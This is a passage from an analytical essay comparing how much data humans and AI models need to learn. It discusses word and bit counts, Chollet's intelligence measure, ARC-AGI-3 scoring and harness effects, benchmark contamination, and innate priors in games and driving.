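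For a learner that acts and gets feedback, we can count interactions instead. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had a small "student" model write 331,200 very short stories and a larger "teacher" model rate each one for readability, coherence and creativity. A million words of input in this form raised the student's ratings as much as 410 million extra words of ordinary next-word training.

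The apparent multiplier of 410 counts only the million words that the experimenters gave the student. It leaves out the stories the student wrote and the roughly 15 trillion tokens its teacher had trained on. The teacher's ratings were also used both to train the student and to test it. On standard language tests, the student with the most pretraining barely changed, except that it got slightly better at tracking what happens to objects in a passage.

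Text that a learner reads more than once can be counted once or every time. One of the baseline models in the same study read 100 million words ten times, so it used either 100 million words or a billion. The smaller number is more useful for asking whether developers will run out of text, since rereading requires more computation but no new text. The larger number is fairer in a comparison with people, because estimates of the words a child hears count repeated phrases, such as "good night", every time.

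Some learners also practise on experience they generate themselves. Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of human games and then from 13,300 years of games against versions of itself. A human can become competitive in well under a year. AlphaStar used about twenty times as much experience as a human if only the human games count, and more than ten thousand times as much if its own games count too.

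AlphaZero, a program that learned board games, trained on 40 million games against itself. A commenter on the essay, apparently Byrnes, imagined a case in which it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and played the rest "in its head". He would still want to know about the 40 million, because they are an important part of how such a system learns. He added that a person replaying a memory is mostly not paying attention to anything else, so in people imagined experience replaces sensory experience instead of adding to it. He accepted that counting only real data makes sense for an engineer who has little data and plenty of computation. A robotics company, for example, has to pay for robots that fall in real trials but not in imagined ones. The sheet should therefore list real and imagined experience separately.

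We can count all of a learner's experience or only its experience of the new task. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. But by age 16, a teenager who is awake 16 hours a day has also spent about 93,000 hours watching how things move. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which is roughly 330 million hours at 30 miles an hour. That is about 17 million times as long as the teenager's driving practice but only about 3,600 times as long as the teenager's waking life. Even the smaller ratio may be too high, because it treats every mile as training data.

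### The data line for Kimi K2 and the 18-year-old

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, an 18-year-old has been awake for about 105,000 hours, which comes to 210 million words. Patel rounds this to 200 million.

The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2*, gives 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens. That is about 11.6 trillion words, so the model was trained on about 55,000 times as many words as the person encountered. If we count each word as one token, as Patel does, the ratio rises to about 74,000. His ratio of close to a million is for models trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens.

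The person's word count is the less certain part of this ratio. Mayer Martins and colleagues estimate that a child encounters between 100 million and a billion words by the age of 13. If the same rate continued to 18, Kimi K2 would have been trained on between 8,000 and 84,000 times as many words as an 18-year-old has encountered.

### Recounting in bits

People learn from more than words, though. A child who hears "hot" while reaching for a stove also sees the stove and feels the heat. If we count everything that reaches the senses, the person may have used more data than the model.

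Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second, so the child has received roughly 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data. A language model's training text came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about one-fiftieth as much, although a person would need 170,000 years to read it at eight hours a day.

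Knoche extended the calculation to age 12 and corrected several of its factors.

| Factor | LeCun's figures | Knoche's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerve fibres per eye | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| Bits per fibre per second | 80 | 10 |
| Multiplier for having two eyes | 2 | 1.2 |
| Waking seconds by age 12 | 2 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Total bits of vision | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Tokens of text | 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹³ |
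| Bits per token | 16 | 4 |
| Total bits of text | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Vision divided by text | 200 | 15 |

The largest correction is to the data rate of each optic nerve fibre. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from measurements of guinea-pig retinas, that a human eye sends about 10 million bits per second, or 10 bits per fibre. LeCun had assumed 10 bytes per fibre, eight times as much. Knoche also allowed only 20 percent extra for the second eye, since both eyes see nearly the same scene.

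For text, Knoche used a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, the largest he listed for an open model. He counted 4 bits per token, an estimate of the information in each token that assumes four characters per token and one bit per character. LeCun had counted the 16 bits needed to store a token. The larger corpus and the lower bit count happen to cancel out.

The corrected ratio of 15 probably still overstates the child's data relative to the text. The text figure excludes nearly all redundancy, but the vision figure excludes only the redundancy that the retina removes. A child who looks at the same bedroom wall every night receives new bits but learns very little from them. Counting the text at 16 bits per token would reduce the ratio to about four.

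Other ways of counting give very different totals. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* counts signals at the sense receptors, before the nerves compress them, and estimates 159 petabytes over 30 years. That is about a hundred times Knoche's rate per second. LeCun has also changed his comparison. At a conference in 2026, he put a four-year-old's visual data and all the text on the internet at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes each, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

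At Knoche's rates, the 18-year-old in the comparison sheet has taken in about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ bits of visual data, and Kimi K2 about 6.2 × 10¹³ bits of text. The person encountered 55,000 times fewer words than the model but took in about 70 times as many bits.

Patel also tried to include the senses, but counted them in tokens. He estimated that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still far fewer than the 15.5 trillion used to train Kimi K2. His estimate works out to between a few dozen and a few thousand tokens per waking second, and matching Kimi K2 would take about 41,000. Knoche, also counting in tokens, thought a child's non-text experience plausibly did match the largest text collections. The disagreement is therefore about how finely to divide what a person sees into tokens, and there is no standard for doing so.

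It is also unclear whether a bit of vision teaches as much as a bit of text. Lex Fridman, interviewing LeCun, suggested that language is already highly compressed and may contain more wisdom per byte. LeCun replied that most human knowledge comes from interacting with the physical world, and that language is only an approximate description of it.

### Blind and deafblind people

We can test whether bits are a good unit by looking at people who receive far fewer of them. Byrnes wrote that more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain is visual, and more than 99.5 percent is visual or auditory, though he gave these figures from memory and had not checked them. Yet he described people born blind, and deafblind people, as "basically just as smart and competent" except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Patel makes the same argument, but neither cites a study of intelligence in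 blind or deafblind people.

If Byrnes's percentages are right, an 18-year-old who has always been blind has taken in at most about 4.5 × 10¹³ bits, somewhat less than Kimi K2. A deafblind person has taken in about half as much. A sighted person's seventyfold lead over Kimi K2 would therefore disappear without any comparable loss of general ability, so most of those bits can't have been necessary for that ability.

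Knoche guessed that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might together supply as much data as vision. If so, a blind person would still receive about half as much data as a sighted one, and far more than Kimi K2, which would make the argument much weaker.

The argument shows that we can't treat the number of bits as a measure of how much there was to learn. A high-definition film of a chess game contains vastly more bits than the written list of moves, but it teaches hardly any more chess. Even with Byrnes's percentages, the argument doesn't show that people learn little from their senses. Different senses may teach much the same things, which would let a person do without any one of them. A blind child can learn the shape of a cup by holding it, and can learn from other people that the sky is blue.

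Counting only words has the opposite fault, because it leaves out everything a person learns by looking or touching. A word count may still overstate how much language a person needs. Patel points out that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still develop full general intelligence.

Byrnes added that anyone who counts a child's vision should also count the images used to train models. This doesn't affect Kimi K2, which handles only text, but it could matter a lot for models that also learn from images. For example, a billion images of 100 kilobytes each contain 8 × 10¹⁴ bits. If they were added to Knoche's text corpus, the 12-year-old would have received about 2.5 times as much data as the model, rather than 15 times.

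### Filling in the data line

The answer changes completely with the unit and with what the count includes.

| What the count includes | Kimi K2 | 18-year-old | Who used more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words of language | 11.6 trillion | 210 million | Kimi K2, by 55,000 times |
| Bits of text or vision | 6.2 × 10¹³ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | The person, by 70 times |
| The rules of a new card game | 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Neither |

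If the count includes all learning, words are the best main entry because the sheet's task is written. The sheet should also list the bits beside the words, to remind readers that the person learned in other ways too.

None of these ratios is a data multiplier yet, because the two learners have not reached the same level. Kimi K2 probably matched an 18-year-old's grammar long before it finished pretraining, and learned other things from the remaining trillions of tokens. To find the multiplier for a written test, Moonshot AI would have to save copies of the model during pretraining and find the earliest one that scored as well as the person. If that copy had been trained on one trillion tokens, the multiplier would be about 3,600 instead of 55,000. If even the finished model scored lower than the person, the multiplier could not be calculated.

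## How to test learning on unfamiliar tasks

A learner's lifetime total of words or bits includes the experience it needed for every task it has learned. To isolate the experience needed for one task, we can give both learners a task that is new to them and count only the experience they use from then on.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, based a definition of intelligence on this idea. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring new skills over some scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalize from them. If we leave out some weights, his formula for a learner that reaches a set level of skill is the average, over all tasks in the scope, of

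difficulty of generalization ÷ (priors + experience)

The scope is the set of tasks that the claim covers. A learner that picks up board games quickly may learn languages slowly, so a result for one scope is weak evidence about the other. Priors count only if they help with the task, and experience is the information the learner receives about the task while learning. Suppose two English speakers pass the same Portuguese exam, one after 100 hours of lessons and the other after 40. If the second already spoke Spanish, and knowing it saved her 80 hours of lessons, she used the equivalent of 120 hours and was the less efficient learner.

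Difficulty of generalization is the share of the test's solution that isn't already in the best solution to the practice material. If a child memorises that 7 × 8 is 56, the difficulty is zero when the test question is 7 × 8, higher when it is 70 × 80, and higher still when it is a word problem about tiling a floor.

Chollet expressed these quantities in terms of the length of the shortest computer program that solves each task. No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly. It is mainly useful as a guide to designing tests.

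The formula also shows why a high score on a practised task is weak evidence of intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives an extreme example. The foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on a set of public games by replaying moves people had made. The difficulty of generalization is zero, so the program has no intelligence by Chollet's definition. A program that masters a board game through 40 million practice games also rates poorly, because the practice is in the denominator.

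### A puzzle with a handful of examples

Chollet introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

In an invented puzzle of this kind, the first example is a black grid with one red cell in the second column, and the answer is the same grid with the whole second column red. The second example has a blue cell in the fourth column, and the whole fourth column is blue in the answer. The test grid is larger and has a green cell in the third column and a yellow one in the seventh. Most people would fill the third column with green and the seventh with yellow, although each example started with only one coloured cell.

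The puzzles are designed to hold the terms of the formula steady. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. Each has only a few examples, so everyone gets the same small amount of experience. To even out priors, the puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, and not on language or school subjects.

People spend about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 on one from the harder ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in 2025. The puzzles were much harder for programs at first. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By November 2026, the leading models solved 98.5 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

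A lower score can still be the better result under Chollet's definition. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that CompressARC, a method that learns from a single puzzle at a time, scores roughly 20 to 34 percent on ARC-AGI-1. A large language model scores far higher, but only after training on trillions of words. Which is more efficient depends on how much of that training we count as a prior for the puzzle.

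### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Models get little more instruction than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and players have to discover that there are guards, what the keys do and what counts as winning.

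Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules learned in earlier ones. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys, and green doesn't mean "go". The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished every level, so saying that humans can solve all the games doesn't mean that everyone can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

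### The scoring rule

The score depends on the number of actions the player takes, compared with a human baseline. To set the baseline, the foundation ranks everyone who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle person, or the slower of the middle two. If the baseline is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the level score is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

For a level with a baseline of 20 actions, this gives the following scores.

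| AI's actions | *h*/*a* | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 2, reduced to 1.15 | 132% |

The last row shows a small inconsistency in *ARC-AGI-3*. The text gives the maximum level score as 115 percent, but the formula squares 1.15, which allows a score of 132 percent.

Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. Suppose an AI matches the human baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and five times as many on the third, and never finishes the fourth. Its score is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 4)/15, or about 11 percent. If it had matched the baseline on all three levels, it would have scored 40 percent, which is the maximum for completing those levels because a game's score can't exceed the weighted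 share of levels completed.

Official runs stop an AI once it has used five times the baseline on a level, so a completed level scores at least 4 percent. A total below 4 percent therefore means the AI left levels unfinished, not just that it was slow.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. This is roughly right, but an action count also includes moves that a player would need even after learning the game. Suppose someone who already knew the level could finish it in 12 actions. If a person new to the level takes 20 actions and an AI takes 16, the person uses 8 actions for learning and the AI uses 4. The AI takes 20 percent fewer actions in total but half as many for learning, and a data multiplier for learning should compare only the learning actions.

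### The scores and the two harnesses

The best model at the March 2026 release was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 percent according to the April revision of the paper. Under the 4 percent rule, it completed at most an eighth of the levels by weight. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent, up from a previous record of 7.8 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness.

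A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes each new grid to the model, returns the model's move to the test and determines what information the model keeps between moves. With the foundation's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for the model. For Astra, this harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long.

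ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
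| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Memory affected Astra's score far more than effort did. Astra scored higher at the lowest effort setting with its memory intact than at the highest setting without memory. Runs with memory also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each instead of $26,000 to $50,000. Because the two headline scores come from different effort settings, the fairest measure of the harness's effect is the 36-point gap in the first row.

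OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the foundation's tests of Astra support the same conclusion. The very low scores in the spring were therefore probably partly due to models losing access to their earlier reasoning and moves.

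The Standard harness is better for ranking models because it treats all developers' models alike. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. With this harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. That is good evidence that Astra needs less experience than a typical successful player to learn games of this kind. ARC Prize does not claim that this result makes Astra an AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most real work.

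The most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9 percent against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent.

Other developers have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize lists 97.46 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, then 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100 for GPT-6.2 in November. These scores differ by less than three points, far less than the effect of changing Astra's harness, so they are not enough to rank the four models without knowing the harness behind each score. Even with that information, ARC-AGI-3 now does little to distinguish the leading models.

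### Training on similar puzzles

A developer can defeat a test of unfamiliar tasks by training the model on similar ones. For example, the developer can have the model generate thousands of grid puzzles and try to solve them, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the correct solutions. This can work even if none of the private test puzzles leak. If the practice puzzles are numerous and varied enough, any private puzzle will resemble one of them, and the model will barely have to generalize.

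The foundation believes this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code ARC uses. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material.

A model that has practised in this way should score high on the familiar format and much lower when the format changes. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Practice on grid puzzles could explain this drop, but so could good reasoning combined with poor exploration, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 require exploration and the puzzles in the earlier tests don't.

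People can also put their own solutions into the harness. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0 on another. This suggests that the strategies came from the researchers and helped only where they fit.

ARC-AGI-3 is open to the same problem. Its private games are designed to have different rules from the public ones, which makes practice less useful, but a developer could still generate thousands of games in the same format to train on. A near-perfect score can't rule out such training. A high score on a new format on the day it is released would be much stronger evidence of learning.

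### Priors and perception

People see an ARC puzzle as a coloured picture, while language models usually receive it as rows of numbers. A person sees a red square on a black background as one object. A model reading the numbers row by row has to work out that a 2 in one row and a 2 directly below it belong together. The picture lets people use prior knowledge from years of seeing objects, but the number format makes such knowledge harder for the model to use.

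*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats each puzzle as a task of turning one image into another. A model built for images starts with useful assumptions, such as that neighbouring cells are related, and these may explain much of the performance that we would otherwise attribute to fast learning.

Researchers disagree about how much perception matters in the games. The foundation argues that it isn't the limiting factor, since Opus 4.6 could nearly master a game from the same text once it had the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) takes the opposite view in its subtitle, *Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's evidence shows that the text is readable enough for some games, but not that it is as helpful as a picture. A direct test would change the display and keep the rules the same. If people became much slower when they saw only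 numbers, or a model became much faster when it saw images, part of the original gap came from perception.

### Computation left out of the count

The action count doesn't include thinking. A model can reason for a million tokens before each move, or write a program that tries thousands of moves in its own copy of the game, without adding to the count. Astra wrote such programs when a third harness let it run code. For the maze game, it wrote separate programs to find routes, fight guards and predict patrols. The human testers had no such tools and no notepad.

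On the comparison sheet, Astra therefore does better than people on experience and worse on cost. Its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Electricity equal to the energy used by a tester's brain would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. None of these figures measures computation directly, because prices include profit and the fees also compensate testers for their travel and patience, but they show large differences that counting actions does not capture.

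A score reported without its cost can't show whether a model learned more from each move or just used more computation on it. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* addresses this by plotting scores against cost per task. The foundation's prize competition instead limits each entry to one GPU and nine hours, with no internet connection.

### A person and a model watching the same videos

Measuring how quickly a learner improves requires scores after several different amounts of experience, not just one. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (Zhao, Fountas and Wang, 2026) plots performance against experience for language models and people learning chess openings from the same YouTube videos.

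The models' parameters stayed fixed. The system first generated questions about each video and kept those that a model couldn't answer unaided. It then wrote a kind of textbook from the videos and revised the chapters until the model answered more of the questions correctly. In the test, a model looked up relevant chapters and answered 110 multiple-choice questions based on 24 other videos.

| Videos studied | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
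|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 48% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| Average of four models | 39% | 47% | 53% | 60% | 63% |

People scored higher than the models and often needed only one good video to understand an opening. The models kept improving as they studied more videos. This fits the common view that people learn more from each example, but the evidence from people is very limited. Zhao and colleagues answered the questions themselves, did not say how many of them took part, and described the result as a small-scale reference, not a representative estimate.

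The human curve starts at 12 videos, so we can't tell how much chess people learned from the videos and how much they already knew. If the same people answered the same questions in all four sessions, they may also have improved through repetition. A better experiment would recruit a few dozen beginners, test them before the first video, and split them into groups that watch different numbers of videos.

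The models also did more with each video than a person watching it once. Writing the textbook took an average of 102 model calls per video, at a cost of about 38 cents. The sheet should record 48 videos for both learners on the data line and the repeated processing on the computation line.

### What in-context learning shows

The models' parameters never changed, so everything they learned from the videos was in text that they could read. This is in-context learning with a very long set of notes. Astra also learned in context on the games, and the gap between its two harnesses helps show that much of what it learned was in its reasoning, which the Standard harness removed.

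In-context learning can be fast because the model has already learned most of what it needs during training. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, divide the model's job into inferring which task the user means and then carrying it out. If a model can already do a thousand tasks, the prompt needs to supply only about 10 bits to identify one of them, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A few examples can easily supply that much. The model needed vastly more information during training to learn how to do all thousand tasks.

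The same reasoning applies to tasks the model has never seen, if they combine familiar parts. With 50 known ideas, such as "reflect", "fill the column" or "avoid the moving object", there are 19,600 ways to choose three. Identifying one of these combinations takes just over 14 bits of information. A model might therefore learn a new game within a few dozen moves, even though its training took trillions of tokens. People likewise learn their tenth card game much faster than their first.

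Fast in-context learning is good evidence that a trained model can be data-efficient on new tasks, at least when those tasks are made of parts it knows. It isn't evidence that the training method was data-efficient. People who say AI learns slowly and people who say it learns quickly can both be right, because the first group may be talking about pretraining and the second about what a model does with a prompt.

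The prompt also limits what a model can learn from it. Mguni and colleagues prove that if a prompt carries too little information to distinguish between tasks, some error remains however good the model is. In their example, patients rate their pain from 1 to 10. Two patients with slightly different levels of pain may both say 4, and no amount of training will let a model tell them apart. Similarly, no example in the column puzzle shows two coloured cells in the same column, so neither a person nor a model can be sure what colour such a column should become.

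In-context learning is also temporary unless the result is saved. A written textbook like the one in the chess experiment partly solves this, but the model has to find and reread the right chapter each time. To compare how well a model and a person retain a skill, an experimenter could teach both a new game, test them again a week later, and count any saved notes as part of the model's resources.

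## Why people need less data than machines

A trained model can learn a new game from a few dozen moves, but only after training on trillions of tokens. An 18-year-old can do the same after encountering about 210 million words. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this gap, and more than one can be right. The same explanation may account for most of the gap in a video game but very little of it in language.

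### Priors from earlier life

A person who tries an unfamiliar video game already expects ladders to be climbable and spikes to be dangerous. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by hiding the familiar cues it depends on. The researchers built a game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, then redrew it in several ways without changing its basic structure or the shortest route to the door. A different group of 120 people played each version, and nobody told them the goal.

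| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need unusual key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 |
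| Plain blocks hidden among identical decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Objects, their meanings, usable surfaces and similarities all hidden | 20 | 40 |

Very general expectations mattered most. People lost more time when they couldn't tell which things were objects, or when similar things no longer looked alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key. Recognition still helped. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did so when the key and door were plain blocks.

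In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the experimenters raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the 20-minute average excludes the people who quit, the true slowdown was more than elevenfold.

People might also have slowed down because the redrawn games were harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game with similar changes. Hiding objects, their meanings or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program, which suggests that people slowed down because they could no longer use their priors. But the program took nearly twice as many actions when similar things looked different. Its convolutional network processed every part of an image in the same way, so its design included a prior about similarity.

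These priors appear to explain only part of the gap. In another simple game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the program about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. Redrawing that game raised the human figure to 6,500 actions, which cut the ratio to about 600. Even if people had slowed down elevenfold, as they did in the larger game, they would have needed only 33,000 actions, about 1/120 of the program's total.

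Other priors could account for some or all of that remaining factor. Players of the redrawn games still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When the experimenters turned the game on its side or reversed the keys, the average time rose from 1.8 minutes to about 3 minutes. They also built a version that hid the object cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They themselves found it extremely hard to finish, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times, but they didn't report how long newcomers would take. The experiment shows that priors matter a great deal, but not whether people would still learn faster than machines without them.

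Priors can also make people learn less. In one small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal, and went straight to her. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### The learner driver

Learning to drive is the most common example of the gap in data needs between people and machines. A teenager needs only 20 to 30 hours of practice, but starts with 16 years of learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Tesla has millions of times more driving data than a teenager gets from practice alone, but only a few thousand times more if those years are counted.

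Steven Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a learner's 30 hours of practice with the experience of a company's whole fleet, and he proposes a fairer test. Suppose an engineer gave a learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Byrnes argues that no general learning algorithm known today would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he reasons, somebody would already have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

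This is a good reply to anyone who thinks earlier experience explains everything, because the machine in the test gets earlier experience too. But the reply is weaker because nobody has run the test. Companies may have avoided it because it would cost too much or because the resulting network would be too big for a car. Byrnes rejects both reasons, and a company could indeed demonstrate such a system with the computer in a building, linked to the car by radio.

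Samuel Knoche, who thinks most of the gap can be explained away, gave about a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of continuous driving is 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times what Byrnes allowed but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life. If Knoche is right, a machine could learn to drive from less total experience than a person has had, but this wouldn't show that it could add driving to its other skills in 30 hours.

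### What evolution could supply

Evolution shaped the brain's design long before any individual's experience begins at birth. Some people therefore argue that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, and that a child's learning is more like fine-tuning, the shorter training developers give a model that has already been pretrained. On this view, it is unfair to compare a child with a network whose parameters start out random.

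Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of frontier models take up terabytes. His figure is too high, because the genome has about 3 billion letters and each is one of four possibilities, which makes 2 bits per letter, or 750 megabytes. Kimi K2's parameters take up about 1,300 times as much space, and the brain's synapses store about 170,000 times as much by the estimate in *Brain Efficiency*. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body, so not all of its capacity is available for the brain.

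The argument works against the idea that the genome specifies the strength of each synapse, but less well against the idea that evolution supplied useful knowledge, because a small file can describe something very large. For example, Minecraft's program generates a practically endless landscape of hills, caves and forests from a set of rules. The rules can ensure that every tree stands on the ground, but they couldn't store a street map of Lisbon. Similarly, the genome could give a child some general expectations about objects, but not the details of the place where the child grows up.

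The order in which infants acquire priors fits this idea. Dubey and colleagues cite research showing that babies have a basic notion of an object by two months, start grouping similar things at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at around 18 to 24 months. Removing the priors that appear earliest also hurt adult players' performance most. This doesn't prove that the earliest priors are innate, since a two-month-old has already been awake for hundreds of hours.

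Evolution could also have supplied reward functions, which determine what a learner finds worth pursuing. People are born with hunger, pain, curiosity and an interest in other people, and these direct their attention to useful experience. Patel thinks evolution probably found good loss functions (the measures of error that learning reduces) and good settings for learning, while the learning itself still happens within one lifetime. He credits Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, with the view that the loss functions were the more important of the two.

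There is some direct evidence that a small change to the reward can save a lot of data. In the smaller game, a standard reinforcement learning program hadn't come close to winning after 10 million steps, because it received a reward only at the end and almost never got there by chance. A program with an added reward for curiosity won after about 4 million actions. A curiosity reward takes only a few lines of code, so it would easily fit in a genome. But the program with the curiosity reward still needed 1,300 times as many actions as people, so this kind of curiosity can't be the whole explanation.

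The brain's structure may also reduce the amount of data people need. The convolutional design gave the program its prior about visual similarity with almost no data, and the brain's wiring may provide many such priors.

Finally, evolution could have found a better learning rule. Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each parameter contributed to it. The brain almost certainly does something else. Researchers have invented many rules that neurons could plausibly follow, but Knoche points out that none has beaten backpropagation on large modern networks. That is a reason to doubt that a better rule explains why people need less data, although the brain could use a rule that nobody has thought of.

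Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks people need less data because of how they learn. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". According to *From the Age of Scaling to the Age of Research*, a summary of the interview, he argued that people also learn mathematics and coding quickly. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for coding, so he suggested that "people might just have better machine learning, period".

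This argument has some force, because specific innate knowledge about ladders or faces doesn't help with algebra. But algebra may use older abilities, such as following a sequence of steps or imagining objects in space. It also isn't obvious that people learn mathematics quickly, since most have about a decade of lessons and forget much of what they learn.

### Practising in imagination

Someone moving a sofa through a narrow door can imagine several angles before lifting it. A machine can do something similar if it has a world model, a network that predicts the results of possible actions. It can then practise on its own predictions, so it needs fewer real attempts.

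EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the successor to the Atari program that inspired Kokotajlo's thought experiment. It compresses each screen into a short list of numbers and predicts how these numbers and the score will change after each action. Before each move in an Atari game, it picks eight candidate actions and compares them in 16 short simulations. It also revisits earlier games and uses its latest world model to find better moves, so it can learn from the same moment of real play many times.

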